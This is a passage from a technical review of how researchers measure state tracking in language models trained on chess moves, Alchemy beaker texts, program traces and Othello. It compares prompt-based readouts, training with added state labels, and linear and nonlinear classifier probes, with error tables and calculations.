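| End-Actual | 50,000 | 0 | 16 | 30 | 25 | 71 |
| End-Actual | 200,000 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
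| End-Other | 15,000 | 2 | 173 | 90 | 80 | 345 |
| End-Other | 50,000 | 1 | 15 | 54 | 72 | 142 |
| End-Other | 200,000 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 49 | 81 |

Even the model trained on the fewest games almost never answered with an unreachable square. It had learned the board's geometry from square names that the network receives as 64 unrelated symbols.

On End-Actual, as the training set grew, wrong piece movements fell from 168 to 1, blocked paths from 48 to 10, and check errors from 40 to 12. On End-Other, check errors fell least, from 80 to 49. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that a model with enough data can learn which type of piece is on the starting square, but that tracking all the other pieces remains difficult. A bishop's type is a single fact, whereas whether its path is clear depends on every square along the diagonal. Whether a move leaves the king in check depends on where the king is,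 which enemy pieces could reach it, and what stands between them.

The comparison slightly understates how much the models improved on blocked paths and checks. Each wrong answer has only one label, so a prompt where the model had the wrong piece could not also count as a blocked path. On End-Actual, the share of blocked paths among prompts that passed the first two tests fell from 5.8% to 1.0%, still a far smaller drop than the one for wrong piece movements.

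The count of wrong piece movements also misses some mistaken identities. If a model mistook a queen for a rook, it would answer only with moves along ranks and files, which a queen can also make. The mistake would appear only in R-precision, because the diagonal squares would be missing from the top answers. The count could catch the reverse mistake, since a model that took a rook for a queen might answer with a diagonal move. Queens account for 204 of the 1,000 End-Actual prompts. A model may also have identified many pieces from the shape of their latest move, so the near-absence of wrong piece movements does not show that it can follow a piece through a long series of ambiguous moves.

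Checks caused the highest error rates. The table breaks down the check errors of the model trained on 200,000 games, leaving out prompts with any other type of error.

| Situation | End-Actual | End-Other |
|---|---|---|
| King in check, king asked to move | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| King in check, another piece asked to move | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| King not in check, king asked to move | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
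| King not in check, another piece asked to move | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

When the king was in check and the prompt named another piece, the model left the king under attack in 7 of 26 cases on End-Actual and in 16 of 33 on End-Other. The samples are small, but the rates are far above the average. The named piece can legally move only to a square where it blocks the attack or captures the attacker, and UCI text does not mark the check. The model therefore has to detect the attack, find its line and match that line with the piece's own moves in a single prediction.

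The zeros in the last row are less impressive than they look. When the king is not in check, moving another piece can illegally expose it only if that piece is pinned. A pinned knight can never move legally, and other pinned pieces often can't either. The researchers asked only about pieces with at least one legal move, so their prompts left out most pinned pieces.

An illegal answer is therefore more informative than a legal one, though it can still come from either an incorrect board state or a poor grasp of the rules. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the models may imitate the avoidance of blocked paths and checks in the training games without learning a general procedure. Consistent with this, the moves with blocked paths were longer on average than the legal ones. A longer move needs more empty squares, so it can reveal mistakes that a short move would not.

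### Limited attention and recurrent networks

In a standard transformer, each layer can draw on every earlier token in the text, which is called *full attention*. The computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, and researchers have designed alternatives that need less. Toshniwal and colleagues trained several of these alternatives on the same games. The table gives legal-move accuracy in percent, with End-Actual before the slash and End-Other after it.

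| Model | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, full attention | 74.0 / 65.5 | 92.9 / 85.8 | 97.7 / 91.9 |
| GPT-2 small, 50-token window | 69.5 / 60.4 | 86.0 / 80.9 | unclear |
| Reformer | 71.0 / 61.5 | 86.4 / 76.6 | 88.0 / 77.0 |
| Performer | 65.4 / 57.9 | 89.2 / 80.5 | 95.8 / 90.5 |
| LSTM | 60.2 / 52.5 | 73.8 / 67.2 | 93.4 / 86.1 |

The entry is missing because the windowed model's published scores for 200,000 games are probably a copying mistake. All five are identical to the Performer's in both the 2021 version and the AAAI version. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, repeats the identical scores. The Performer's accuracies of 95.8% and 90.5% match its separate error counts, which add up to 42 and 95 illegal answers per 1,000. The windowed model's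 scores have no such check.

A window of 50 tokens covers about 25 moves, while the test prefixes have at least 51. With 50,000 training games, the window reduced End-Actual accuracy from 92.9% to 86.0%. Information from older moves could still reach the prediction if each layer applies the window separately, as is usual, because each layer can pass information forward to the next, and twelve layers could together span a whole game. The position determines which moves are legal, apart from the history behind castling and *en passant*, so a model that carried an accurate board forward would have little need for old moves. The drop suggests that models learn to look up old moves directly more easily than they learn to relay the board through the layers.

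The Performer can draw on the whole game, but it replaces full attention with an approximation that takes less compute. Its main weakness was identifying the piece. On End-Actual it made 235, 41 and 8 wrong piece movements at the three training sizes, against 168, 16 and 1 with full attention. Identifying a piece in UCI requires finding the earlier move that brought it to its square, and approximate attention may make that move harder to find. The Reformer uses hashing to select which tokens to compare. Its low score with 200,000 games is weak evidence about tracking, because the researchers had trouble training it at that size.

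An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, cannot look back at earlier text. It did worst with the two smaller training sets, but with the largest it came within about four points of GPT-2 on End-Actual. This does not necessarily contradict Merrill and colleagues' finding that one recurrent layer was enough for their tracking tasks, because training may not find a solution that a network can represent. These LSTMs also had only 24 to 32 million parameters, fewer than half as many as GPT-2 small.

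In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million games in UCI notation to output the complete position after every move. At about 8 million parameters, three modern recurrent networks got the entire position right between 96.6% and 99.1% of the time on real games, compared with 74.4% for a transformer. At about 18 million parameters, all four exceeded 99.8%, though they still made errors on random games. Walker and Lyons gave their networks the correct board during training, which the 2021 models never received, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. The results do show that the LSTM's poor performance does not apply to recurrent networks in general.

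### How strategy affects the answers

The main objection to an ending-square prompt is that the answer depends on the model's representation of the board, what it has learned about the rules, and its predictions of what a player would do. Toshniwal and colleagues themselves say that the answer partly mixes what the model has tracked about the board with what it has learned about good play.

Their own results support the objection. The two kinds of prompt use the same 1,000 prefixes, so the pieces are in the same places. Yet the model trained on the most data made 23 illegal predictions on End-Actual and 81 on End-Other. If the answers depended only on the board and the rules, the choice of piece should matter much less.

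Some of the difference comes from the mix of pieces. Kings make up 318 of the End-Other prompts but only 130 of the End-Actual ones, and kings are more likely to end up in check. Toshniwal and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and its effect can be roughly estimated from their error tables. On End-Actual, the model made blocked-path or check errors on 6 of 130 king prompts and 16 of 870 others, or 22 in total. At those rates, it would have made about 27 such errors on End-Other, but it made 75. The larger number of kings therefore accounts for about 5 of the 53 additional errors. The error rate was also higher among rook prompts alone, with blocked-path errors on 3 of 355 in End-Actual and 17 of 267 in End-Other.

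Most of the gap must have another source, plausibly that the questions are unusual. In one End-Other example, Black's king is in check and the prompt names the queen on c8. The model predicted c6, but the queen's only legal move is to c7, where White can capture it. Players almost never make such a move, so the training games contain few examples of it.

The formula for prompt readout shows how a question of this kind can distort the answer. There, b(s | h, q) is the probability that an ideal reader assigns to position s after reading the prefix h and the query q. By Bayes' rule,

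b(s | h, q) ∝ b(s | h) · p(q | s, h),

where the last factor is the probability that a player in position s would choose to move the piece on q, and ∝ means "proportional to".

Suppose the reader is 95% sure of the correct board before the query. On that board, moving the piece is a blunder that players make one time in a thousand. The other 5% goes to a mistaken board on which players would move the piece one time in ten. Multiplying each board's probability by the chance of the move gives 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for the correct board and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 for the mistaken one. The query therefore reduces the probability of the correct board from 95% to 16%, and the reader gives a wrong answer.

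A language model may not do this calculation internally, but training on human games rewards predictions that match it. Accuracy on End-Other can therefore understate how well a model tracked the board before the query. Accuracy on End-Actual can overstate it, because a good player's choice of piece is evidence about where the other pieces are.

The model's preference for good moves also lowers R-precision. In the running example, the bishop on f1 can legally go to a6, but White would lose it to the pawn on b7 and get nothing in return. A model trained on sensible games should therefore give a tiny probability to both a6 and the illegal square g2, and training does little to rank a6 above g2. The 85.6% on End-Actual therefore reflects both gaps in board tracking and a learned tendency to avoid bad moves. Toshniwal and colleagues expected a low score for this reason.

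### What a legal answer establishes

A legal answer is evidence about only a few squares. For the bishop to go from f1 to b5, the squares e2, d3 and c4 must be empty, and b5 must not hold a white piece. A model could answer b5 with these four squares right and most of the rest of the board wrong. R-precision also tests a6 and g2.

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that if producing valid continuations requires an estimate of the state, a model that produces them has tracked the relevant state. A single valid answer often doesn't require such an estimate, because less information is enough. Their measure compares the full sets of moves that two positions allow.

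A guesser who knows which piece is on the query square and how it moves, but nothing about any other piece, can only choose at random among the squares that piece could reach on an empty board. A bishop on f1 could reach seven squares, five of which are legal in the example, so the guesser would be right 71% of the time. A knight on f3 could reach eight, of which five are legal, so the guesser would be right 62.5% of the time.

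This guesser could improve without learning where anything else is. Short moves need fewer empty squares, so a preference for them would raise the score. Patterns from other games would also help. For instance, when a bishop leaves f1, the e2 or g2 pawn has usually moved already, and the guesser could learn which is more common. Even exact moves may be partly predictable, because a player often recaptures on the square where the opponent has just captured, and that square is one of the last tokens in the prefix.

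Toshniwal and colleagues report a random baseline for exact moves but none for legality, so we do not know how close such a guesser could come to 97.7% on their test positions. Matching that score would be hard, because the largest-data model gave an answer with a blocked path or an exposed king in only 22 of 1,000 End-Actual prompts, and the positions in those prompts appear nowhere in its training games. The most natural explanation is that the model uses the locations of other pieces in most cases. The results do not show whether it uses a general method or many partial rules that happen to work in ordinary games.

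The accuracy scores also measure one question at a time. If errors on different pieces were independent, a model with 91.9% accuracy would be right about every piece in only 43% of positions with ten movable pieces. The real figure is probably higher, since errors cluster in difficult positions such as those with a check, but a model with a high score per prompt can still often make a mistake somewhere on the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested GPT-2-style chess models against adversaries that look for such mistakes. For most of the models, at least one adversary succeeded close to 100% of the time.

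A larger test set would make these scores more precise, but strategy would still affect them, because every ending-square prompt has the model predict where a piece will go. Prompting for a piece's current square would avoid most of this problem, but that requires piece letters, which plain UCI does not contain.

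## Controlled experiments that add state descriptions to the training text

Toshniwal and colleagues inserted some of the missing piece letters into the training games, a method they call *randomly annotated piece type* (RAP). A model trained this way can answer a question about where a piece is now, and its answer depends much less on what a good player would do next. The same group later tried a similar approach in English, training a model to write out the contents of seven beakers. Both experiments add labels that plain text lacks, so a high score doesn't show what the model would have learned from the text alone.

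### How a piece letter asks for a location

The researchers write each training game in UCI notation and, with a fixed probability of p percent, put the moving piece's letter before each move. At 15%, the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 might become the tokens e2, e4, P, e7, e5, g1 and f3, with a letter only before Black's pawn move. Both colors use the same capital letters, so P shows the type of piece but not its color. The training procedure stays the same.

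In these texts, the token after a piece letter is always the square where the piece stands before it moves. A prompt that ends with a piece letter therefore tests whether the model can predict where a piece of that type currently stands. In SAN, by contrast, the square after "N" is the knight's destination.

At test time, the researchers leave all letters out of the game history and add one at the end as the query token:

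`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 N`

It is White's turn, and White has knights on f3 and b1. Both can move, so both squares are correct answers. The answer g1 would suggest that the model had not tracked the knight's move to f3, and c6 would suggest that it had not tracked whose turn it was, because the knight on c6 is Black's.

In the notation used earlier, the readout is p(x | h, N), where x is a starting square. Strategy still affects which knight the model picks, but either choice is correct. A model that represents the board correctly but rates a move by the b1 knight as weak will output f3, which is still scored as correct. The rules still matter a little, because only pieces that can move count as correct. After the letter R, the only correct answer is h1, since White's own pieces block the rook on a1, so a model that outputs a1 is marked wrong even though there is a rook on that square.

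For comparison, the researchers trained models on games with a piece letter before every move and kept the letters in the history at test time. The example then reads `Pe2e4 Pe7e5 Ng1f3 Nb8c6 Pd2d4 Ph7h6 N`. This makes the question much easier because the history already names each piece that has moved, whereas with RAP the model has to work out from unlabeled moves which squares hold knights.

### How accurately the models located pieces

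The test uses the same 1,000 game prefixes as the ending-square prompts. A *Start-Actual* prompt ends with the letter of the piece the player moved next, and a *Start-Other* prompt ends with the letter of a different type of piece that could have moved. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training games | Piece letters | Start-Actual, legal | Start-Actual, R-precision | Start-Other, legal | Start-Other, R-precision | Start-Actual, exact |
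|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | RAP | 91.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 78.8 |
| 15,000 | Always | 99.2 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 86.9 |
| 50,000 | RAP | 98.2 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 88.0 |
| 50,000 | Always | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| 200,000 | RAP | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 91.8 |
| 200,000 | Always | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 91.1 |

After training on 200,000 games, the RAP model made no errors on the 1,000 Start-Actual prompts, so its true error rate on such positions is probably below 0.3%. Its R-precision was also 100%, so whenever a player had two movable knights or rooks, the model ranked both of their squares above all others. R-precision on ending squares was always far lower.

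Strategy also appears to interfere less with predicting starting squares than ending squares. When the prompt named a piece the player had not moved, rather than the one they had, legal-move accuracy at the largest training size fell by 0.4 points for starting squares and 5.8 points for ending squares. Strategy still affects the exact-move score, which counts only the piece the player chose. The RAP model scored 91.8%, compared with 86.0% for a random choice among the correct squares.

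That 86.0% also implies that most prompts have only one correct answer (72% of them, if none has more than two). But some prompts can be answered correctly without following the game, by guessing a usual square for the piece. Kings account for 387 of the 1,000 Start-Other prompts, and a king often stays where it castled for much of the game. The published results include no baseline for such guessing.

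With 15,000 training games, the RAP model was about eight points less accurate than the model that always had piece letters. The difference is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to locate pieces when the history does not name them, because the second model also received four times as many piece letters in training. With 200,000 games, the difference disappeared.

Like an ending-square prompt, a starting-square prompt covers only movable pieces of the player whose turn it is, and the researchers again left out pawns. It cannot be used to ask the model whether a given square is empty or whether a player may still castle.

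### Effects on move prediction

Piece letters also changed how well the models predicted ordinary moves. The next table compares plain UCI models with RAP models, both tested on histories without letters. It lists the number of wrong piece movements per 1,000 End-Actual prompts.

| Training games | Best p | Perplexity, plain → RAP | End-Actual legal moves (%), plain → RAP | Wrong piece movements, plain → RAP |
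|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 25% | 23.6 → 15.9 | 74.0 → 88.4 | 168 → 20 |
| 50,000 | 25% | 11.6 → 10.4 | 92.9 → 94.9 | 16 → 3 |
| 200,000 | 15% | 7.7 → 7.4 | 97.7 → 97.0 | 1 → 0 |

RAP's reduction in perplexity is equivalent to about 0.57 bits per move with 15,000 training games and about 0.06 with 200,000. Adding games to the smallest set helped more than adding RAP, since the plain model trained on 50,000 games had lower perplexity and higher legal-move accuracy than the RAP model trained on 15,000.

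The gain came almost entirely from identifying the piece on the starting square. This did not help the model check whether the squares in between were empty. On the smallest training set, among answers that fit the way the piece moves, the path was blocked in 5.8% when the model trained without letters and 5.9% when it trained with them. Toshniwal and colleagues also found no consistent trend in the other types of error.

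The researchers chose p by training models with six values from 5% to 100% and keeping the value that gave the lowest perplexity on separate games. A low p gives the model few labels to learn from, while a high p makes the training games less like the test games, which have no letters. At 100%, every training move had a letter, and the model's perplexity was too high to fit on the researchers' chart.

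Even at 15%, the mismatch between training and test is considerable, because only about one training game in 4,000 would have no letters in its first 51 moves, the length of the shortest test history. The transformers handled this mismatch at every training size. Letters helped the LSTM on End-Actual only with 50,000 games, where legal-move accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. With 15,000 and 200,000 games, accuracy fell slightly.

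### A classifier probe for seven beakers

English has no equivalent of a UCI starting square, so reading a state from a model of English requires another kind of query. The experiments here use Alchemy, a set of short texts about seven beakers of colored liquid. Each text lists what every beaker contains, then gives human-written instructions, such as draining a beaker, mixing its contents or pouring it into another. A program can compute the contents of all the beakers after each instruction.

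Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used a classifier probe on this task. They further trained two pretrained language models, BART and T5, to predict the next instruction. In both models, an *encoder* turns the input text into activations and a *decoder* writes the output. They then froze the encoder and trained the probe, a linear classifier, on its activations.

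For each beaker, the classifier receives the average activation over the words that describe the beaker's initial contents. The encoder processes the whole text at once, so these activations can also reflect later instructions. The classifier compares the average with the encodings of sentences like "the second beaker has 2 green" and picks the best match.

With BART, the classifier gave the right contents for 75.0% of beakers, but it got all seven right in only 7.6% of cases. With T5, the figures were 75.5% and 14.3%. A baseline that assumes nothing has changed since the start is right for 62.7% of beakers, though never for all seven. When a randomly initialized network replaced the trained one, the classifier was right for 64.9% of beakers, so pretraining and further training together added about ten points.

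Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, examined which cases the classifier got right. An instruction affects at most two beakers, so most beakers keep their initial contents. Many others end up empty, often because an instruction says to drain them, which gives the answer whatever they held before. These two easy groups make up 87.6% of the cases. The classifier was right on 86.8% of them, but on only 3.1% of the rest, which require combining the initial contents with later changes.

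The whole-world score fits this finding. If errors on different beakers were independent, a classifier with 75% accuracy per beaker would get all seven right 13% of the time, but BART's classifier did so 7.6% of the time. Most texts contain at least one changed beaker, so errors on changed beakers make nearly every complete answer wrong.

Li and colleagues also ran an *intervention*, changing the model's activations and checking the effect on the output, to test whether the model uses this information. They wrote two texts that began with the same beaker contents and ended by draining different beakers. They encoded both texts, then took the second text's activations for the beaker it drained and used them to replace the matching activations in the first text. If the activations represent contents, the decoder should now behave as though both beakers were empty.

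After the swap, 57.7% of the instructions BART generated were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 20.4% and 16.1% for the two texts without the swap. For T5, the share was 75.4%, compared with 37.9% and 29.1%. This is direct evidence that the decoder's output depends on what the encoder stores about a beaker. But the swap replaces everything stored at those words, not only the information the classifier uses, and draining is one of the easy cases. The experiment also used computer-generated instructions, which are simpler than the ones people wrote.

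### Training a model to write out the state

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, gave the state to the language model itself during training. They used BART again, with the same input of initial contents and instructions so far. A program turns the current state into text, such as "the first beaker has 1 red, the second beaker has 2 purple", and places it between two special markers. The researchers compared two ways of adding this text to the output the model learns to produce:

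- **Multitask training** treats the state and the next instruction as separate outputs for the same input. The training loss is p times the loss on the state plus (1 − p) times the loss on the next instruction.
- **Randomly added state**, or RAS, puts the state before the next instruction with probability p. Otherwise the model learns to write the next instruction alone. This is close to RAP, with a full description in place of one letter.

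In both variants, the opening marker works as the query token. When the researchers give it to the decoder, the decoder continues with a description of the beakers. To grade the answer, they score every possible description of one beaker and take the most probable. There are 210 possible descriptions, one for each way to fill a beaker with up to four units of liquid in six colors. During training they shuffle the order of the beakers so a prompt can start with any of them.

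The table compares both variants with a plain BART model trained only to predict the next instruction. The state scores for the plain model come from Li and colleagues' classifier.

| Measure | Plain model | Multitask | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven beakers correct | 7.6% | 57.8% | 49.3% |
| Single beaker correct | 75.0% | 92.2% | 90.1% |
| Possible next instruction chosen | 48% | 70% | 74% |
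| Perplexity | 2.98 | 2.91 | 2.91 |

The two variants must have succeeded on some of the hard cases. If Kim and Schuster's proportions apply, then even if both models got every easy case right, the multitask model would need to get at least 37% of the hard cases right to reach 92.2%, and RAS would need at least 20%, compared with 3.1% for the classifier.

Training a classifier on state labels leaves the language model unchanged, so the classifier can only use what the model already stores. In multitask training and RAS, the labels change the whole network. The difference between 7.6% and 57.8% therefore reflects both a new way of reading the state and a model that has learned to compute it, so these results do not show that a prompt reads the state better than a classifier.

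### Whether the state affects the next instruction

A model could learn to describe the beakers when asked but ignore their contents when it writes instructions. To test for this, Toshniwal and colleagues made 100 test items for which they knew every instruction that could be carried out. For example, draining three units from a beaker that contains two is impossible. The model ranks 100 candidate instructions, and its answer is correct if the top-ranked one is possible. A random choice is correct 45.56% of the time, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points.

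The plain model scored 48%, which is close to chance, but with only 100 items the sampling error is large. The standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 100), or about 5 points, so the 95% range runs from 38% to 58%. The plain model may therefore have a modest ability to pick possible instructions that this test was too small to detect.

The gains from state training are too large to be chance. The multitask model beat the plain model by 22 points (3.2 standard errors), and RAS beat the plain model by 26 points (3.9 standard errors). But RAS answered only four more items correctly than the multitask model. Even if RAS got every item right that the multitask model did, plus those four, chance alone would make all four favor the same model one time in eight. The researchers would need a larger test to support their conclusion that RAS is best at using the state.

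A difference in tasks may explain why the plain model scores low here, when BART's instructions in the intervention experiment fitted the text it was given 96.2% or 87.7% of the time before any swap. In the intervention texts, one beaker has just been drained, and the model has to avoid instructions that need liquid from it. In the test of 100 items, the model ranks a fixed list, in which an impossible instruction may still look like typical Alchemy text. BART may use a simple fact such as "this beaker is empty" but fail to use exact amounts.

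### How much the labels contribute

Anything a plain UCI model learns about pieces comes from the moves. RAP loses this advantage because it adds piece letters to the training text. With letters added to 15% of moves, one pass through the 15.0 million moves in the largest training set includes about 2.25 million letters, or 11 per game. The two smaller sets, at 25%, have about 925,000 and 275,000. Each letter creates a training example of the same form as a test prompt, with a history, a letter and the square where that piece stands. A perfect score therefore shows that the network can learn to locate pieces from labeled examples, but not that it would have learned to from moves alone.

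The labels are sparse compared with full supervision. Walker and Lyons trained their networks on 75 labels after every move (64 for the squares and 11 for the rest of the state), 500 times as many per move as RAP at 15%. The moves already determine which piece is on each square, so the letters add no new facts about the game. But a fact can follow from the text and still be hard to learn from it, and with 15,000 games the model clearly learned something from the letters that it had not learned from the moves alone.

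The ending-square errors help separate the two cases, since both plain and RAP models can answer those prompts. With 15,000 games, adding letters reduced wrong piece movements from 168 to 20, so the RAP model's 91.3% on starting squares is weak evidence about a plain model. With 200,000 games, the plain model made only one such error and the RAP model none, so the plain model had apparently learned nearly as much about piece types as the RAP model had from labeled moves. This inference is indirect, because identifying the type of piece on a given square is a different task from locating a given piece, and a model that mistakes one piece type for another can still name a legal ending square.

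State labels also failed to help in another chess experiment. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained some models with an added classifier that predicted the whole board from the last layer. This had a negligible effect on *soundness*, the property that a model's chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. During training, the classifier and the move prediction pulled the activations in almost unrelated directions. The smallest training set had 500,000 games, more than twice as many as the largest set in the RAP experiment, at which the benefit had already nearly vanished. The classifier was also separate from the move output, whereas a piece letter is part of the text the model uses to predict the move.

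Classifier probes also need state labels, and the choice of labels can greatly change the result. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tested this on simple stories in which people walk between rooms and carry objects. The activations came from Qwen2.5-7B, which was frozen, so the labels could not change it. One decoder, trained directly on where the objects were, reached 51.5% accuracy. A similar decoder reached 98.1% by learning where the people were and who held each object, then applying a fixed rule that an object is wherever its holder is and otherwise stays put. Without a learned way to carry facts from one sentence to the next, this second approach reached only 46.2%, so much of the tracking took place in the decoder.

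Ordinary language can also be used to read a model's world state without any state labels. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave models short stories in which people move objects, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to a correct and an incorrect statement about an object's final location. In the Pythia models, which were not trained to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion.

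They then studied the effect of instruction training in another model family, OLMo 2. It raised accuracy by up to 52.4 points when a model had to name the location in words. It did not improve accuracy on the comparison of probabilities, where the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Training a model to answer questions can therefore improve its answers without improving its tracking. Instruction training is much broader than training on state labels, so this finding does not establish how RAP works, but it is a reason to test a model trained on state labels with more than the question it has practiced.

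Kim and Schuster trained a model called T5 to complete sentences about what a box contains after objects have moved. The model still tracked some of the changes when the test used different objects or longer sequences of moves than the training, where a model that had only memorized answers would fail. The result shows that labeled examples can teach a method that works beyond those examples, but it doesn't show that the model had the method before training.

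Toshniwal and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that the researcher has to know the question before training the model. With RAP, the researcher can use the letters to ask where a type of piece stands, but asking later about castling rights requires new annotations and a new model. Their approach also requires the true state and a fixed way to put it into words, both of which most real text lacks.

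### Models that write out program variables

Computer programs meet both requirements, because a computer can run them and record every variable. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team used such records to train Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model described in *CWM* (2025). Its training data include traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace alternates between a line of code and a list of the local variables, separated by special markers.

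*Debugging code world models* (2026) illustrates the format with a function that receives 3 and adds 1. The state is `{"x": 3}` before the addition and `{"x": .., "y": 4}` after it, where the two dots mean that x has not changed. To query the model, a researcher gives it the program and a marker for where the trace begins, similar to the opening marker in Alchemy. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that the model reliably predicts line-by-line execution.

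A code model's success here is weaker evidence of hidden state tracking than a correct RAP answer. In the RAP test, the history contains only moves, so the model has to work out the position within a single prediction. A code model writes each state into the text before it predicts the next one, so it can look up a variable's last written value and apply one more line of code instead of recomputing from the start. Writing out the states also avoids the depth limit that applies when a transformer has to answer in a single prediction.

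*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) also uses state questions about chess, as extra training for a model that has to choose good moves. The model has to state facts about a position in some tasks and give legal moves in others. But it receives the board itself, so these tasks train it to read a position rather than track one through a game.

Code World Model was trained mainly to program better, and what plain code would have taught it is a secondary question. The team wanted the model to learn what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like. They also added 75 million traces that another language model had rewritten as ordinary prose, hoping the skill would carry over to other tasks. However, researchers must still choose the questions in advance. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes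 to a file, so this training gives the model no format for reporting them.

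## Classifier probes on game-playing models and the objections to them

A classifier probe takes a model's activations as input rather than its text, so it can test for facts that the model's output format can't express. Researchers have trained such probes on language models for Othello and chess and recovered nearly the whole board. But the probe is also trained, so part of a high score may come from what the probe learned. Prompt readout doesn't require training a probe, so it avoids some of the problems that training causes, but it introduces others.

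### How a linear board probe works

As a transformer processes a token, each layer outputs a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained chess models whose activation vectors have 512 numbers. The probe for one square multiplies this vector by a table of weights:

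P = softmax(a · W)

Here a is the activation vector and W is a matrix with 512 rows and 13 columns. The columns stand for the six types of piece on each side and an empty square. Multiplying a by W gives 13 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Each of the 64 squares has its own matrix, so a probe of the whole board at one layer has 64 × 512 × 13 weights, or about 426,000.

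During training on labeled positions, an optimizer adjusts W to raise the probability of the correct class, while the language model stays frozen. In the running example, White has a bishop on f1 and is about to move, so the probe for f1 is right if it assigns the highest probability to a bishop that belongs to the player to move.

This probe is *linear*, meaning each score is a weighted sum of the activations. The contents of a square are not a weighted sum of the moves in the text, so Karvonen argues that a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already done the hard part of the calculation. A *nonlinear* probe has at least one extra layer, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. It may find information that a linear probe misses, but it may also do more of the calculation itself.

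Researchers also use the columns of W to test whether the language model relies on the information that the probe found. For example, they add the "empty" column for f1 to the activation vector, which raises the probe's score for an empty f1, and check whether the language model also behaves as if f1 were empty.

### Othello-GPT and the color of a disc

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, one player using black and the other white. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer GPT model, on lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that are already filled when the game begins.

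A move in this notation is a single token, so a prompt cannot give half a move for the model to complete. The model can only predict where the next disc will go. Which squares are legal depends on the colors of many discs together, but no token means "black" or "white", and no prompt can test the color of a single disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, who used probes to look for an internal board, cite the chess experiments of Toshniwal and colleagues as their starting point and add that those experiments did not examine what form such a board might take.

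The researchers trained one model on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games do not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

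The table shows how often probes on the model trained on random games classified a square correctly at their best layer. The last row comes from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), in which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed the same model with different labels.

| Probe | Labels | Untrained network (%) | Trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
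| Linear | black, white, empty | 73.3 | 79.6 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 74.6 | 98.3 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 37.0 | 99.6 |

An untrained network scores as high as 73.3% because its activations still carry information about which squares have appeared in the text. Over a whole game about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that could separate empty squares from occupied ones, and guessed every color, would be right on about 47 + 53/2, or 73.5%, of squares. The linear probe for black and white therefore found little beyond which squares were empty. (The 37.0% in the last row looks too low to be a fair baseline, since a probe could score about 47% by always answering "empty".)

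Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda and colleagues probed the same model but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, so that a black disc counted as "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. With these labels, a linear probe was enough to recover the board.

A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and a number t, which is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m · t = 1 and white when m · t = −1. To find the color, a linear probe needs a weighted sum, am + bt + c, that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways for a disc to be black give

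a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

and adding these gives c > 0. The two ways for it to be white give c < 0 by the same argument, so no weights work. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t and recover the color, which fits its 98.3%.

Both groups then edited the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took 1,000 positions, picked a disc in each, and changed the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the opposite color. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model had never encountered such boards, so it could not have memorized their legal moves.

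With the linear probe, the edit takes a single addition. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer and got 0.10 errors per position. They got 0.02 when they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc. Without the edits, there were about 2.7 errors per position in both tests.

### Chess-GPT

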